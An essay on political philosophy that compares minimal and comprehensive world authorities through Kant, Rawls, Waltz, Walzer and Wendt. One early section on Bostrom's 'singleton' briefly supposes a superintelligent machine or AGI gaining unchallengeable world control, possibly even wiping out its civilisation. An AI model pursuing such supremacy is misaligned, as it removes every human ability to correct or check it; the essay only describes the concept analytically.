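# Minimal and Comprehensive World Authorities: How Far the Classical Objections to World Government Reach

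## What are a world state, a minimal world authority and a singleton?

World government is the idea of uniting humankind under one political authority. Early in the fourteenth century, Dante argued for a single emperor who would judge disputes between kings. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French cleric, proposed a permanent congress of European princes, whose members would together take up arms against any prince who defied its rulings. After Hiroshima, atomic scientists lobbied for a world federation that would have controlling atomic energy as one of its main tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) gives the history of these proposals and the resistance to them, including Immanuel Kant's warning in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally lapse into anarchy.

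Advocates of world government have wanted different things. Dante wanted an emperor who would possess the whole earth, and thought this would free him of ambition because he would have nothing left to want. Albert Einstein, writing in 1946, wanted a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. An argument that refutes Dante's proposal may do little to weaken Einstein's. Before weighing an objection, one therefore has to know what sort of authority it was aimed at, and the terms for the different sorts are less settled than they look.

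### Anarchy and the state

Students of international relations use "anarchy" to mean only that states have no common authority above them that makes and enforces rules. The idea matters most to realists, who treat world politics as a contest for power and security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes the realist view that each state has to see to its own survival because nobody else will. *Why a World State is Inevitable*, by the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), describes a familiar result, the arms race. A state with no aggressive plans arms itself because it cannot be sure of its neighbours. The neighbours arm in response, which gives the first state more reason for fear than it had before.

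Anarchy in this sense allows a good deal of order. Thomas Hobbes, who thought that individuals needed a sovereign to stop them from fighting each other, considered leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last". Hedley Bull and other members of the "English school" later argued that states without a ruler can still form a society with its own norms. But they have no standing enforcer to act when a powerful member breaks the rules.

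Inside a country the state does that job. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the modern state as the group of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber insisted that a state can be defined only by this means, not by its ends. A government that runs schools, pensions and railways is therefore a state, and so is one that only guards the border and punishes murderers, provided each holds the monopoly.

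Wendt applies the definition to the planet, so a world state is an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Wendt finds four requirements in the definition. Those who control armed force must act as a team and cannot decide independently. The people subject to that force must accept it as rightful. The organisation must have the exclusive right to enforce the law, and it must be able to act as a single agent. The definition does not cover who runs services such as hospitals, and Wendt says explicitly that culture, the economy and local politics could stay under local control.

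"World government" is a looser term. The legal scholar Richard Falk, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, reserves it for a body with compulsory settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. That comes close to a world state. The term is more useful if it covers any common political authority over all humankind, including one that lacks some of a state's powers, because Falk's definition excludes several of the more modest proposals without argument.

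### Unitary governments, federations and leagues

Common authorities also differ in their relationship to their members. In a unitary state, the central legislature may delegate powers to regions but can typically take them back at will. In a federation, a constitution divides powers between the centre and the member units. Neither can change the division alone, and both act directly on citizens. A confederation or league has a weaker centre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), its members typically may leave, they hold vetoes on many issues, and the centre has only the authority they delegate to it. The centre's decisions bind member governments but not their citizens directly, and it often has no tax base of its own.

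The United States has been both a confederation and a federation. The Articles of Confederation of 1781 gave the thirteen states a central government too weak to enforce law, provide for defence or secure trade between them. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 was instructed only to revise the Articles, but it produced a federal constitution instead. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the new plan by arguing that it provided two things the Articles lacked, central enforcement and laws that applied to individuals. The League of Nations remained confederal. Article 5 of its Covenant required the agreement of every member present for most decisions, which in effect gave each country a veto, as Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) point out in *A History of Global Governance*.

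Kant recommended a "pacific federation" of free states, but it was to acquire no power like that of a state, so today it would be called a confederation. In recommending it, he was therefore not endorsing anything like the American constitution. As Wendt observes, states keep their sovereignty under Kant's arrangement, and anarchy remains the organising principle of the system, however peaceful it becomes. A world federation that controlled armed force would end that anarchy.

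### Bostrom's singleton

All of these terms imply that the supreme authority would be a political institution run by humans. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) wanted a word without that implication. He defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He gives it the power to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and the power to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

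A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine, if it were powerful enough that nothing else could endanger it or thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it could take over the world. Bostrom's last examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same fundamental values, those values and the people holding them would together count as an agency in the broad sense Bostrom intends. A moral code that tells its followers to favour one another might also qualify. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to the whole population.

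Bostrom's singletons could be as different as a dictator and a moral code, but all could solve global coordination problems. They could stop an arms race, for example, or a scramble to colonise space that would waste resources everyone might have shared. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. Writers on AI safety have since adopted the word. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum where many of them publish, gives as examples an artificial general intelligence that has undergone an "intelligence explosion" and a world government with mind control and surveillance. The entry also allows for a singleton that wipes out the civilisation it rules.

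Bostrom calls world government one type of singleton among many, but a world government must be strong to be a singleton. Even if every country on Earth had belonged to the League of Nations, the League could not have stopped a great power that chose to ignore it, so it would not have met the definition. A strong government of the whole Earth would not meet it either if independent space colonies lay within reach.

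### Four ways to limit an authority

When people say that a world authority should be "limited", they may mean any of four things.

*Scope* is the range of matters on which an authority makes and enforces rules. A central bank's scope is small. In *State-Building*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) remarks that the head of the US Federal Reserve makes one important decision every six weeks, whether to raise or lower interest rates, while a public school system makes hundreds of thousands. An authority with small scope can still have large effects. Fukuyama blames incompetent central bankers for Russia's hyperinflation in the early 1990s.

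*Structure* is the way an authority's power is divided among levels, branches and members. The United States, for example, divides power among the branches of its federal government and between that government and the fifty states. An authority can divide its power without having less of it, as the defenders of the American constitution knew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamilton and Madison told critics who feared an overbearing centre that the remedy lay in how the central authority was composed, not in restricting the extent of its power in fields such as defence.

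*Capacity* is what an authority could do if it chose to, whatever its rules allow. For example, the law may confine a national army to repelling invaders, and in a settled democracy the army may obey for a century, but throughout that time it has the weapons to depose the government.

*Permanence* is how hard it is for those governed to change, leave or remove the authority. The European Union ranks low because a member state may legally withdraw, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, whereas an American state has no such right.

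An authority can be small on one of these and large on another. The best evidence for this concerns scope and something close to capacity. Fukuyama plotted states on a graph with the scope of their functions on one axis and the strength of their institutions, meaning how well they can carry out and enforce what they undertake, on the other. The United States has a narrower scope than most rich democracies and strong institutions. France and Japan do more and are also strong. Turkey and Brazil took on many functions and performed many of them badly, while Sierra Leone had a narrow scope and weak institutions. These placements are rough judgements, but changes over time also show that scope and strength are separate, because two countries that reduced their scope moved in opposite directions on strength. Russia shed functions after communism and became so much worse at the ones it kept that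 it could not collect income tax. New Zealand shed functions in the 1980s and got better at the rest.

Fukuyama's "strength" measures performance at given tasks, which differs somewhat from capacity in the sense needed here. A central bank can be superb at its one task without being able to arrest anybody. Fukuyama also notes that ability varies from task to task within a single state. Many governments, for example, are good at jailing journalists but cannot register a business. An authority with a large capacity in one field therefore may not have a large capacity in all of them. It is harder to determine whether the ability to keep the peace is also limited to its own field or brings most other powers with it.

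Proposals for limited government have often given the government few tasks but a great deal of force. The article *Minimal State* explains that Robert Nozick's "minimal state", which only protects people against violence, theft, fraud and breach of contract, must still have a monopoly or near-monopoly of legitimate force in its territory. Similarly, a 1949 resolution before the US House of Representatives called for a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace and prevent aggression". The Federation of American Scientists lists John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford among its sponsors. They were asking for a federation whose powers would be limited to very few matters but adequate to overrule anyone on them.

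In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, the world federalist Joseph Preston Baratta sorts the plans of that period into "minimalist" and "maximalist". The maximalist example is a draft world constitution, published in 1948 by academics led by Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago, that aimed at justice as well as peace. The minimalist example is *World Peace through World Law* (1958), in which Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed to rewrite the United Nations Charter to abolish war while leaving most other problems alone. Yet their plan would have disbanded every national military force over ten years and left a World Peace Force as the only armed body. The world government they proposed is therefore among the smallest in scope, though it is hard to think of one with greater capacity.

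Bostrom's definition belongs in the same category. It requires a singleton to have two powers but not to use them. For example, a singleton must be able to levy taxes but need not levy any. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. The definition therefore requires strong capacity but leaves scope open. It also leaves structure open, since a singleton could be a republic or a dictator. It only partly settles permanence. Nobody can remove a singleton against its will, but the citizens of a world republic might still amend it through its own procedures.

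Scope and capacity may be hard to separate for a moral code, though they can be separated for governments and machines. A code has no force beyond what its followers do in obeying it, and Bostrom counts it as a singleton only if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

In this report, a *minimal* authority makes and enforces rules on only a few matters, such as war and weapons of mass destruction. A *comprehensive* authority governs most of what a modern national government governs. "Thin" and "thick" would be natural words for this contrast, but Wendt uses them for two kinds of recognition, which means being treated by others as a subject who counts. Thin recognition is the legal standing of an independent person, the same for everyone who has it. Thick recognition is respect for what makes a particular person or people special. A government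 could regulate every detail of its citizens' lives and grant them only thin recognition, so Wendt's terms don't describe how much an authority does.

Separating scope from capacity divides the old debate about world government into two questions. The first is whether Kant and later critics objected to an authority that governs nearly everything, or to any authority that nobody can resist. The second is what would stop an authority created to enforce only a few rules from going beyond them, if it had enough force to uphold them against the strongest state on Earth.

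## What kind of world government did Kant, Rawls, Waltz and Walzer reject?

### Kant's universal monarchy

The most influential objection to world government is about a sentence long and comes from the *First Supplement* to Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war for good. Kant considered merging all states under one superior power, but he preferred separate states, even under a constant threat of war, because "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He warned that a universal monarchy would be a soulless despotism that stifled "the seeds of the good" and then gave way to anarchy, so humankind would lose its freedom and later its peace.

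Kant says that laws weaken as a government covers a larger area, and he concludes that such a government will be despotic. But weak laws might instead lead to neglect, and Kant doesn't explain in this sentence why rulers whose laws carry little weight would turn to arbitrary command.

By "extent" Kant seems to mean land and people. Pauline Kleingeld points out in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that he wrote in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* that a union of states could grow too large to govern or to protect its members. If that is what he meant, his worry has little to do with scope. An authority that only enforces a ban on war covers as much of the Earth as one that also runs the schools. It has fewer laws to enforce at a distance, which may help, but it still has to enforce the ban in the most remote provinces.

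Kant's definition of despotism doesn't mention scope either. He calls a government republican if it separates the power to make laws from the power to carry them out. A despotic government carries out laws it has made itself, so the ruler can treat the public will as his own. Kant calls democracy "necessarily a despotism" because he means by it a system in which the whole people both makes the laws and carries them out. On this definition, whether a world authority is despotic depends on whether it separates these powers, not on how many laws it has.

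Kant did not reject every world government, either. In the main text of the essay, he argues that the only reasonable way for states, like individuals, to leave lawlessness is to submit to public law and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everybody. States don't want this, so they "reject in practice what is correct in theory". He recommends a league of free states as a "negative surrogate" for a world republic, but admits that hostilities could break out again under it at any time. Kant therefore dreaded one kind of world government and held up another as an ideal. Scholars still disagree about whether his dread extended to the second kind.

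### Conquest, colonies or sheer size

Kleingeld thinks Kant's objection to universal monarchy does not apply to a federation of states that keep their own governments. On her reading, a universal monarchy is an empire, formed when one strong state absorbs the rest. Kant's language supports her. He says that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world. The National Interest's *Immanuel Kant and the Myth of Perpetual Peace* quotes a passage in which he calls universal monarchy a "monster" that swallows its neighbours and then dissolves. Kleingeld adds that Kant never criticised the creation of the United States, which was a federation of states that kept their own governments.

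Kant recommended only a league because he thought a world federation had to wait until peoples chose it, which he once guessed would take thousands of years. He thinks that individuals without a state are better off even in a bad one, because they have no legal order to lose. States, however, already have laws at home. If strong states could force weak ones into a union, they would set the terms and might destroy the institutions through which some of the weaker peoples govern themselves. Kleingeld argues that, for Kant, forcing a state to join would be wrong even if the union were just and the state were a tyranny, since the tyrant's subjects may want to be rid of him without wanting to join this particular union.

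*In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) disputes the view that the league is only a stage on the way to a world state. It argues that Kant's basic principles favour a voluntary league over a world state, and that his position is consistent because states without law differ from individuals without law.

Arthur Ripstein reads the remark about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism, but the reason Kant gives in that sentence is the extent of government. Kant certainly had colonies in mind. The essay condemns Europeans for treating America as land without owners, and for bringing soldiers into India under the pretence of trade and spreading famine and rebellion there. *It's Not about Race*, an article on the origins of Kant's anticolonialism, contends that his leading concern at the time was the damage that colonial expansion and rivalry did to the prospects of peace within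 Europe. His concern with colonies doesn't settle what the sentence about despotism means.

In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Bo Fang treats size as central to Kant's objection. Fang observes that Kant thought civil societies had usually begun in violence but did not call them all despotic for that reason, because despotism depends on how a state governs now. So if Kant had objected only to conquest, his objection would not have applied to a world state that already existed. Yet in *On the Common Saying* (1793) he warned that a common constitution for all states might lead to "the most fearful despotism", and added that this had happened more than once "with states that have grown too large". Fang also notes that eighteenth-century writers used "universal monarchy" for a supreme power entitled to intervene in the affairs of all states, whether or not a king held that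 power.

Fang's account of what Kant feared seems to me closer to the text, but Kleingeld better explains why Kant called the world republic correct in theory. The two readings differ less than the dispute suggests, because Kant could have treated a world republic as an ideal while believing that any world state people were likely to build would be unusually prone to despotism.

Fang also offers a reason for the step that Kant left out. Every supreme power tends towards despotism, because the people who hold it are human. Kant's remedy within a single state is open public argument about the laws, which makes rulers hesitate to announce an unjust one. In a world state the public would lose interest, because the government would be far away and its laws so general that few people could trace their effect on their own lives. The rulers would also have less reason to put up with criticism, because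 a world state has no rivals. Kant wrote that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, since a state with rivals needs wealth, and wealth needs some freedom.

There is little evidence for the first half of this claim. Fang cites a review of research on municipalities that found less political participation in larger ones, but this does not show that the same would hold for a world government. In many democracies more people vote in national elections than in local ones, so distance alone does not discourage people from voting.

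If the authority only kept the peace, states would go on governing most of life, and their citizens would have as much reason to follow politics as they do today. Fang doubts that local participation could restrain a world state, but partly because Kant's sovereign leaves little room for self-government below it, and a minimal authority would leave a great deal. It would also escape another of Kant's complaints. He reserved the phrase "the greatest despotism thinkable" for a paternal government that decides how its subjects should be happy, which an authority confined to war and weapons would not do. But a minimal authority would still lack rivals, because if it were strong enough to enforce its rules on everyone, it would have no foreign competitor, however few the rules were.

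### Rawls and the powers of a central government

Two centuries later the American philosopher John Rawls restated Kant's objection and credited it to him. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) imagines representatives of liberal peoples choosing principles for their dealings with one another, without knowing how large or strong their own people is. He thinks they would choose familiar principles such as independence, keeping treaties, non-intervention and respect for human rights. They would allow various kinds of federation but would not endorse a world state. Rawls argues that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife", as regions and peoples fought for their freedom.

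Rawls presumably reasons that peoples want political independence and equal respect from other peoples, and would resist a central government because it would frustrate both wishes. A government strong enough to suppress that resistance would be despotic, and a weaker one would be fragile. This argument works only if peoples would in fact resist, and Rawls says little to show that they would. He supports the claim with a footnote that quotes Kant and lists Hume, Montesquieu, Voltaire and Gibbon among others who feared universal monarchy. Kleingeld objects that Kant's reasons apply only to an empire, which leaves Rawls without an argument against a voluntary world federation. If Fang is right about Kant, Rawls had better grounds for borrowing from him than Kleingeld allows, but he would still need to give the argument himself.

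Rawls defines world government as "a unified political regime with the legal powers normally exercised by central governments". Central governments normally tax, police, regulate trade, control borders and command armies, and many run schools and pensions. An authority with only one or two of these powers is not a world government in his sense. Rawls was also willing to give considerable power to bodies that are not governments, such as an ideal United Nations that might condemn injustice inside a country and, in grave cases, respond with economic sanctions or military force. He says these powers would cover all peoples and extend to their domestic affairs.

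Rawls thought a people's wishes could sometimes be overridden without despotism. He held that no people may secede in order to subjugate another, and gave the example of the American South, which he thought had no right to leave the Union in 1860 and 1861 because it left to preserve slavery.

A minimal authority therefore falls outside Rawls's definition, or at least most of it. But Rawls's peoples keep their own armed forces, whereas a minimal authority on Clark and Sohn's model would disband them. Central governments normally command the armed forces, and if Weber is right, this is close to being their essential power. Rawls's wording does not settle whether that power alone would make an authority a world government.

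Rawls's dilemma weakens as the world government's scope shrinks, because a people that keeps its own courts, taxes and language has less to rebel over. But some peoples may regard the right to arm themselves as the core of their independence, and if one of them refused to disarm, the authority would have to compel it or accept defiance. Kleingeld raises a related problem for Rawls's own proposal, an association of peoples. If the association can make and enforce binding rulings, it begins to look like a federation, but if it can't, two law-abiding peoples who honestly disagree have no way to settle their dispute. Rawls answers that such peoples would have no reason to go to war.

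Other liberals who reject a world state have usually meant what Rawls meant by it, a national government enlarged to cover the globe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Debra Satz, who calls the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false one. It also quotes Thomas Pogge, who would give central bodies the final say in some areas and states the final say in others. Pogge's central bodies could use coercion to enforce the law. William Scheuerman has complained that such proposals bring back essential features of a state while avoiding the name.

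### Waltz and the prize at the centre

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, traced the conduct of states to the anarchy in which they live. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that a world government meant to abolish war between states would lead to civil war. States will give it powers only if it can protect them, and the stronger and more threatening they are to one another, the more power it needs to do so. But as its power grows, each state has more to gain by controlling it and more to fear if a rival takes control first, so states would prepare to fight over it.

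Waltz also doubted that the government would be impartial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected it to pursue its own interests as an organisation at the expense of states' freedom.

Waltz's target is harder to classify than Rawls's. He was thinking of an agency that manages the affairs of states, which sounds comprehensive, but the key step in his argument concerns power. Waltz does not give a formula, but a rough one helps here. Let *L* be what a faction would gain by controlling the centre and using it lawfully. Let *U* be what it would gain by using the centre's force for purposes the law forbids, and *q* the chance that it could get away with this. The prize for controlling the centre is then roughly *L* + *qU*.

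Scope determines *L*. A government that sets taxes, runs schools and chooses official languages creates winners and losers every year, so its lawful powers are worth a great deal. The lawful powers of an authority that only forbids war and certain weapons are worth much less. *U* depends on capacity, and shortening the list of rules does not reduce it. If the authority commands the only army in the world, *U* is something like mastery of the world, and control of the authority is worth fighting for even if *q* is small. A faction with no ambition to rule would also have a reason to fight, because it could not be sure that the other factions lacked that ambition.

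The Praetorian Guard, whose main duty was to protect the Roman emperor, is a fair illustration. In 193 AD its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to a wealthy senator, Didius Julianus. Commanders in the provinces refused to accept the sale, and civil war followed. By contrast, politicians quarrel over who should chair the US Federal Reserve, but they don't go to war over the post, because the chair commands no soldiers.

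Power at the centre does not always start a war. Many national governments could crush any opponent at home, yet their parties still hand over office peacefully because the losers expect to be safe and to have another chance. Waltz assumed that states have too little in common for that sort of trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reinhold Niebuhr, an earlier realist, similarly feared that a world government without a cohesive world society beneath it would have to rule by authoritarian means. Agreeing on a short list of rules takes less cohesion than agreeing on a welfare state, but a short list seems to do very little to help states trust one another with the only army.

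### Walzer and the cultures that need separation

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, objects that world government would threaten some cultures. In a 2004 essay, he defends sovereign states as a means of protecting distinct historical communities, some national and some religious. His main premise, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that some cultures and most orthodox religions need "degrees of separation that are incompatible with globalism". He argues that under the rules of a global state, such groups could not pass on their way of life and might not survive.

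Walzer also argues that people value many different things and pursue them best when many agents try in many ways. This argument does not depend on the worth of any particular culture. He calls it a delusion to hope that a single agent could pursue them for everyone, and he groups the global state with the enlightened despot and the communist vanguard.

Both arguments seem to concern a centralised and comprehensive authority. A community passes on its way of life through schooling, marriage, worship, the use of land and decisions about who may belong. A global state endangers the community by making rules on these matters, especially if the rules are the same for everyone. A ban on nuclear weapons would not regulate any of these matters. An authority that only stops states from attacking each other is not pursuing human values on everybody's behalf, although it rules out any way of life that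 depends on conquest.

Some republicans argue for a world state in order to protect local communities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Kokaz thinks that global capitalism is already uprooting these communities and that only a global state would be powerful enough to protect them. If she is right, an authority confined to war and weapons would leave the groups Walzer wants to save unprotected, since it could do nothing about markets.

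### Many societies under few rules

Libertarian writers reply to Walzer differently, arguing that a common authority could protect separation if it did little else. At the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ so much that no single community could be the best one for all of them. He therefore proposed a "framework for utopia" in which anyone may found a community, persuade others to join it, and live by its rules. A community may be as strict as it likes, for example by banning private property or requiring daily prayer, provided that its members have joined freely and may leave. The framework, which Nozick identified with his minimal state, only keeps communities from attacking one another and protects the individual's right to leave.

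In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration. Each community has its own authority, and none has to be liberal internally. His basic principle is freedom of association, from which he derives a right to leave. He asks communities to respect little else, and he distrusts any central power that would force them to do more, because it could impose its own errors on everyone at once.

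Neither book is a plan for world government, but either scheme could be applied worldwide. A world authority built on one of them would allow most of the separation that Walzer asks for, but it would still have to take a position on two matters that affect the internal affairs of every community.

To protect the right to leave, an authority must at least stop communities from holding members by force. That means hearing complaints, finding out who is being held and sending in officers if a community refuses to cooperate. To make leaving a real option, the authority would also have to regulate how communities own property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada decided that men expelled from a Hutterite colony after joining another church could take no share of the colony's goods, which the Hutterites hold in common. The men were free to leave, but with nothing after a lifetime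 of work. Kukathas would not require this regulation, since he thinks a person can be free to leave even when leaving means losing a great deal.

People who leave also need somewhere to go. Within one country they can move to the next town, but in a world of self-governing communities every habitable place may belong to someone else. Kant noticed this problem in another setting. His law of world citizenship gives a stranger the right to visit a foreign land but not to settle there, and the inhabitants may turn him away if they can do so "without causing his destruction". Under that law, a person could have the right to leave home but no right to live anywhere else. To fix this, the authority would need a migration policy that either compelled some communities to admit outsiders or set aside land for them.

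Children raise a harder question, because they did not choose their community and cannot easily leave it. Nozick thought children should somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but he saw that some communities would expect that knowledge to destroy them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. Even this permissive ruling meant that a court decided how much schooling a religious minority had to accept. Kukathas would largely leave the matter to the communities, and he accepts that some would then give children no schooling or deny them ordinary medical care.

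The authority would not be neutral even if it made no rules about children. Parents and elders would then decide how children are raised, and a right of exit does little for a child who grows up unable to read and unaware that another life exists. If the authority set a standard for schooling, it would govern the main way a culture survives. An authority restricted to war and weapons could leave schooling and the right of exit to existing states, as happens now. It would then add no new threat to the cultures Walzer has in mind, but it would not help the people who want to leave them.

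Of the four objections, Walzer's most plainly concerns comprehensive, centralised government. Rawls's also concerns it, by definition, though his dilemma could recur in a dispute over disarmament. Kant's complaint about paternal rule depends on the scope of government, but his fear of a very large state without rivals does not. Waltz's objection applies to any central authority with enough force to be worth seizing. None of the four discussed an authority with very few rules and overwhelming power to enforce them.

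## How does Alexander Wendt answer the charge of despotism?

Wendt thinks a world state will come whether or not anyone intends it, and guesses it will take 100 to 200 years. He also thinks it would probably not be the despotism Kant feared. The second claim relies on the first, because his answer to Kant is mostly a prediction about which kinds of world state could last.

Wendt calls a world state "inevitable" in roughly the sense that a puppy will become a dog. A normal puppy grows up without aiming to, though disease may kill it first. Similarly, a plague or an asteroid might prevent a world state, and movement towards one can reverse for a time. As evidence that history has a direction, Wendt cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the Earth had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states today. The trend is striking, but it doesn't show that the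 number will fall to one.

### Why fear of war is not enough

Part of the explanation is that war between equals grows more destructive, because states under anarchy compete for better weapons and copy whatever wins. Daniel Deudney argues that nuclear missiles have left states too small to protect their people, and Wendt adds that rivalry between states produces such weapons.

He does not think this would be enough to create a world state. An aggressor with nuclear weapons can expect to die in the retaliation, so states may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Hobbes's argument gives people a reason to obey a state that already exists, but people who don't trust each other may be unable to create one, even if all of them would be safer under it. The soldiers and police of the new state would also be armed and dangerous to one another, and would seem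 to need a further power above them.

Wendt fills the gap with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea of the struggle for recognition. Recognising people means accepting limits on how one may treat them and owing them reasons for exceeding those limits. Slaves and enemies in a lawless world lack this recognition. Wendt holds that people want recognition about as much as they want physical safety, and that it is otherwise hard to explain why anybody fights in a war or joins a revolution. People also want recognition for their groups, because a foreign army may kill them merely for belonging to the wrong one.

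Mutual recognition tends to create a common identity. European states that accepted one another's sovereignty in 1648 also joined a society with rules, and they were willing to defend that society against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. One-sided recognition is less stable, because holding down people who resent their position takes a lot of effort and resources. Hegel thought it also left the master unsatisfied, since he gains little from the respect of a slave whose opinion he considers worthless.

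### The five stages

Wendt describes five stages, each solving a problem left by the one before. They are logical steps more than a timetable, and the world could skip some of them.

Wendt begins with a *system of states*, in which nobody recognises anybody. The strong conquer the weak, and equals fight or prepare to fight until they are worn out and accept each other's existence. They then form a *society of states*, in which governments respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars over territory. These wars kill people who have little to gain from them, and over time those people press their leaders to stop. The result is a *world society*, whose members settle disputes peacefully and extend some recognition to foreigners as individuals. But if a revolution brings an aggressive government to power, the other members have no duty to help its victims. If A and B are at peace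 and C threatens B, A has a reason to help B, because A's quiet border would become dangerous if C conquered B. States that see this form a system of *collective security*, in which a threat to one is a threat to all.

Kant's league stops at about this point, but Wendt gives two reasons why the world would not. First, a state that has kept its sovereignty may leave the system and rearm, and the others have no right to stop it. Second, and more importantly for his theory, a sovereign state keeps the right to decide, alone, that certain outsiders no longer count and may be killed. Even if it promises never to use this right and keeps the promise for a century, the outsiders are still at risk because it could change its mind.

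Wendt recognizes that these faults could just as well send the world back to an earlier stage, so he needs a reason to expect it to move forward. He thinks the memory of past wars would discourage a return, as it did in western Europe after 1945. States that already defended one another would also find it embarrassing to refuse to make that duty binding, since their only reason for refusing would be to keep the option of breaking it. He relies most on the struggle for recognition. He argues that recognition that depends on the goodwill of the powerful is charity, and that people will press for an enforceable right.

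This last argument is in tension with one Wendt makes a page later. He first says that recognition nobody can enforce is not really recognition, then that recognition must be freely given to count. The two claims are compatible if states freely accept a constitution that binds them afterwards, as a person freely signs a contract that a court will enforce, but not if some states join because they have no choice.

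The great powers have the most to lose, and Wendt admits that they can hold out for a long time. He expects small states and armed groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, to wear down their resistance as destructive weapons spread. Middle powers might also federate and become new rivals. He concludes that a rational great power would rather share an enforceable law than face growing threats. But a great power might instead police everyone else more harshly, and Wendt gives little reason to rule this out.

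*Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015), a later lecture, adds a moral argument to the explanation. Supporters of democracy believe that power should answer to the people it affects, yet Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade their country. Wendt thinks a world of liberal democracies would eventually find that contradiction intolerable. The last step then depends on what people come to believe, a more modest claim than his earlier one about puppies.

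### How little a world state might do

Wendt's four features of a state (a monopoly of force, legitimacy, sovereignty and the ability to act as one) allow much variety. The team that controls armed force need not have a single head. Legitimacy rules out armed gangs, but not monarchies, communist states or even charismatic dictatorships. The ability to act as one requires members to think of themselves as a "we" and accept common decisions.

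A world state with these features could be decentralised in three ways. Culture, the economy and local politics could stay under local control. Countries could keep their own armies if some structure could command them to act together against a threat, perhaps as NATO does. No single person or body would need the final say, as long as broad deliberation could produce binding decisions. Wendt thinks the European Union is not far from meeting his requirements within its region, and that a completed version covering the globe would be a world state.

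In the lecture, Wendt goes further and says that a world state might be "quite minimalist", with authority over organised violence but not over education, taxation or most of what governments do every day. He compares national armies under such a state to the police and National Guard units of the fifty American states. This is very nearly a minimal authority, though it would leave nations with far more weapons than Clark and Sohn would have allowed.

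Even so, its power might be hard to limit to a list of subjects. In both works Wendt borrows from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides what to do when the rules give no clear answer, including who is an enemy and may be killed. Wendt wants to move that decision from some 190 governments to the world as a whole. An authority with that power would legislate on few subjects, but in an emergency it would decide how far its own powers reach.

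### The reply to Kant

Wendt holds a world state to two standards, which he names after Weber and Hegel. A world state meets the Weberian standard if it has a legitimate monopoly of force. The Hegelian standard also requires that all members recognise one another as equals and that an impartial authority enforce this status.

In reply to Kant, Wendt says that a world state that met only the Weberian standard, a monopoly of force, could be despotic, and he calls it an "empire". But he argues that it would not last, because the subjects it failed to recognise would keep struggling for recognition. A world state that also met the Hegelian standard, equal recognition, is in his view unlikely to be despotic. He expects the second kind, because he thinks the world will reach a monopoly of force by way of equal recognition.

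The threat Wendt takes most seriously in a Hegelian world state is the distance between the government and billions of voters. Large democracies already have this problem, and he thinks representative government, local autonomy and modern communications would reduce it. In the lecture he points to India, which has more than a billion people and hundreds of languages, and says nobody would call it a despotism. India shows that great size doesn't rule out democracy, but it doesn't answer the worry, discussed above, about a state without rivals, because India has had rivals since independence.

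Wendt also says that democracy is not the only source of legitimacy, and that prosperity, efficiency and the enforcement of equal recognition may matter as much or more in a world state. This weakens his case, because a government could treat all its subjects as equals before the law and still decide for them how they should live. Kant thought paternal government of this kind was the worst despotism. Equal recognition rules it out only if being recognised includes having a say in how one is governed.

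Wendt then asks whether it is not also despotism that sovereign states can use force on outsiders and answer to nobody for it. He mentions the thousands of civilians whom the United States killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. A world state might be hard to hold to account, he argues, but its subjects would have at least some claim on it, while those civilians had none on the United States.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a world of sovereign states is free of arbitrary power, but it is weaker as a comparison of worst cases. A people attacked by a foreign state may have an army, an ally or a neighbouring country to flee to. The victims of a despotic world state would have none of these, so a world state could usually be more accountable than anarchy and still be more dangerous if it became despotic.

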